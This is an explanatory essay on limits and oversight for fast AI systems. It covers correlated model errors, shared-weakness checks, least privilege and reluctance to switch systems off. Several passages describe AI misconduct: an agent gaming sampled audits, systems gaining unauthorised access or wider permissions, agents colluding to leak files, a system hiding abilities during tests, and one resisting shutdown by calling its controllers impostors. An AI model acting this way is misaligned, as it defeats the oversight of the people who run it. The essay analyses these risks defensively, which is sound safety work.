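If an AI system acts faster than people can respond, people have to predict what it will do and set limits in advance. Barrett and colleagues warn that people may predict a complex system's behaviour badly. Setting the trading cap requires only the simple judgement that no firm wants the agent to lose more than $5 million. It is much harder to specify in advance which radar signals mean that a country is under attack.

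Running many copies of a system makes rare faults common. If a fault occurs once in a million actions, an agent that takes 100 actions a day will encounter it about once in 27 years. Together, a million such agents will encounter it about 100 times a day. Testing one copy for a year would have less than a 4 per cent chance of revealing the fault. Scattered errors are usually manageable, because each affects only one customer. They are more dangerous if a single event, such as a software update, triggers the fault in every copy at once.

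A cap, like a position limit, applies to each firm separately, so 80 firms using the faulty agent would lose $400 million in total. An exchange or regulator would have to monitor all the firms together to limit the combined loss.

### Damage that stopping cannot undo

Stopping the trading agent after five minutes instead of fifteen saves money because its losses build up gradually. Switching off a system that has launched a missile might prevent more launches, but it wouldn't undo the first, which could already have started a war.

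Limits on a weapon therefore have to work before anyone uses it. Armed forces can require several people to confirm an order, or prevent one order from releasing many weapons. They can also store warheads separately from missiles, so that people have hours to discover that a warning is false before they could act on it.

Financial losses are also partly offset by other people's gains. Most of the $600 million would go to traders on the other side of the agent's bad trades, so society as a whole would lose much less than the 40 firms would. No such gain offsets the lives and buildings that a missile destroys.

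Many actions can be reversed for a while. A bank can hold a large payment for a day before releasing it, and an armed uncrewed boat can return to port if its owner reaches it by radio before it fires. Designers can often extend this period, but doing so usually slows the system, which makes the choice hard for the armed forces and trading firms that adopted AI because it was fast.

### What the systems have in common

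Forty firms that each built their own trading agent could still fail together if the agents relied on the same price data or cloud computing company. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. In this theory, small failures in a complex system can combine in unforeseen ways and cause a disaster if its parts depend closely on each other, even when each part seems to work.

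Chin gives the example of a highly optimised supply chain, where a minor disruption can lead to a much wider collapse. A factory with a month's stock of parts can wait for a late delivery, but one that receives its parts an hour before it needs them has to stop, and then its own customers run short.

Buying AI models from different companies offers less protection than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. On one set of multiple-choice questions, which 71 models answered, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another set, which 349 models answered, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random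 picks.

Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If every bank buys one of the best models, their mistakes may be more alike than the variety of suppliers suggests.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If 20 employers had chosen at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20 per cent received none. Some of these may have been weak candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so shared errors may explain only part of the difference. The same could happen with loans, leaving a sound business with nowhere to borrow if every bank's AI wrongly rejected it.

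### Checks that fail together

If three officers must approve a strike, and each independently accepts one false warning in 100, all three will accept the same false warning once in a million (100 × 100 × 100). But if all three accept the same AI assessment, and it is wrong about one false warning in 100, they will all be wrong about once in 100. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, makes the officers more likely to accept the assessment.

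Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of having three officers. If a tenth of each officer's errors come from a cause that misleads all of them, they will all be wrong together about once in 1,000 cases, a thousand times as often as if their errors were independent. A fourth officer with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate, so finding the shared cause would help more.

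Replacing the officers with AI models from different companies might make the problem worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

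A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts that would be as useful as the average of several correlated ones:

equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of forecasts and r is the correlation between their errors. Three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, which is in the human range, they are worth about 2.1.

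These were forecasts rather than missile warnings, and newer models may behave differently. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. It warns that this could cause correlated failures as people rely more on AI to supervise other AI. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model to mark another's answers. The marking model scored weaker models too highly because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake itself.

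These results further support the lesson of the Cold War false alarms, that a check should use separate evidence. Asking another model to read the same satellite data might add very little.

Checks can also mislead the people who rely on them. Staff at Barrett and colleagues' imaginary agency examine samples of both the messages the AI agent flagged and those it did not. If the agent could predict which messages they would examine, it could follow instructions on those and ignore them on the rest, and the staff would think it more reliable than it was. Choosing the samples at random, on a computer the agent could not access, would make this much harder.

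People can even make a good system worse. In another version of the example, the agent learns to recognise bomb plots from patterns that work better than the staff's list of keywords. The staff notice that it is not flagging some messages that contain keywords, so they force it to, and inadvertently make it more likely to miss a plot. Their mistake would be understandable, because an agent that ignored instructions for a good reason could look exactly like one that ignored them for a bad reason. An independent check gives people a reason to investigate a disagreement, but does not tell them who is right.

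### How a system could gain more access

A limit is much weaker if the system can obtain new ways to act. If the trading agent could open accounts, a cap of $5 million per account would allow a loss of $50 million once it had opened ten. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can create cloud computing accounts and manage passwords. It could use these powers to give itself more computers or wider permissions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also gained unauthorised access.

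AI agents with modest permissions can do more damage together than any of them could alone. Suppose one agent can read a company's confidential files but cannot send messages, and another can send messages but sees nothing confidential. Each is fairly safe by itself, but if they can exchange notes, they can leak the files together. Somebody who reviewed each agent separately would miss this danger. Barrett and colleagues also do not cover it, because they limit their analysis to a simple loop and exclude interactions between AI agents.

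A system could also ask its user for more access. Stix and colleagues suggest considering whether an assistant should be able to do this at all, because users may agree without thinking through the consequences. A user who receives ten such requests a day will probably stop reading them carefully.

### When people cannot afford to switch it off

Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to because they depend on it. A company might need the income, or a public service might stop without the system. Managers who have staked their reputations on the system may also be slow to admit it has a serious fault.

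Leaving a faulty system on can be sensible. Suppose an AI system that routes payments develops a fault that costs banks $2 million an hour, but switching the system off would stop all payments and cost $50 million an hour. Its operators would leave it running while engineers looked for the fault. If the search took three days, the fault would cost $144 million.

If a manual backup could handle the urgent payments, switching the system off might cost only $1 million an hour, or $72 million over the same three days. The backup would be even more valuable if the fault suddenly got worse, because the operators would already have stopped the system. But they would need to build the backup and practise using it before anything went wrong.

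Early-warning systems make this problem harder. A government that switched one off might not see a real attack, so it would be most reluctant to do so in a crisis, when a false alarm is also most dangerous. A misaligned system in this position might not need to resist shutdown, since people would have their own reasons to keep it running.

A system that resisted shutdown might exploit the way it checks instructions. It should obey a shutdown order only from its authorised controllers, because otherwise an enemy could switch it off. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a misaligned system could therefore claim that its real controllers were impostors. Operators could cut the power without the system's agreement, but this would achieve little if copies were running elsewhere.

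### Whether limits on permission would hold

Limits on permission fail against a system that can exceed them by hacking or persuasion. Stix and colleagues expect their framework to reduce the risk now and in the near future, but they think much more advanced systems might get around it in ways nobody can yet foresee. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their own method would work for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

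People may also misjudge how capable a system is. Barrett and colleagues consider a model that is stronger than its controllers thought, perhaps because it hid some of its abilities during tests, so that safeguards meant for a weaker system are inadequate. They also consider the opposite mistake, relying on a system for a job it cannot do.

Limits on permissions work well when a system is merely incompetent. Such a trading agent does not try to get around its cap, so the cap protects the firm. Limits also restrain misaligned systems that are not yet capable enough to break them, and a failed attempt would give people a warning. Least privilege would therefore prevent or reduce many accidents, but its success with ordinary faults would not be evidence that it could contain a superintelligence.

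How well a limit holds also depends on who or what enforces it. Instructing an agent not to lose more than $5 million offers little protection, because a faulty agent may ignore the instruction. Enforcing the limit with separate software is better. Having the firm's bank enforce it is better still, because the agent would have to deceive or break into another organisation to exceed it. For weapons, the safest arrangement is to keep the software disconnected from the launch controls, so that it can influence a launch only through people.

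Owners may remove the limits themselves. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military pressure to lead owners to give AI systems wider permissions as the systems become more useful. Barrett and colleagues add that organisations may relax their safeguards after a period without accidents, even if they were just lucky. Five years without a serious accident would be poor evidence that safeguards were unnecessary, because even if the chance of one without safeguards were 5 per cent each year, there would still be a 77 per cent chance of avoiding one for five years.

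Stix and colleagues argue that once a system has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control, some malfunction will probably trigger one eventually, so "every deployment is a roll of the dice". But they do not estimate the odds, and the long-term risk depends heavily on them. A 1 per cent chance each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century, whereas a chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up to less than 10 per cent. Many malfunctions would also make a system stop working or do something useless, without causing a catastrophe.

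Even a small annual chance of permanent harm is hard to justify if people could avoid it by not connecting the system. Stix and colleagues would therefore rule out some uses of AI, including direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.
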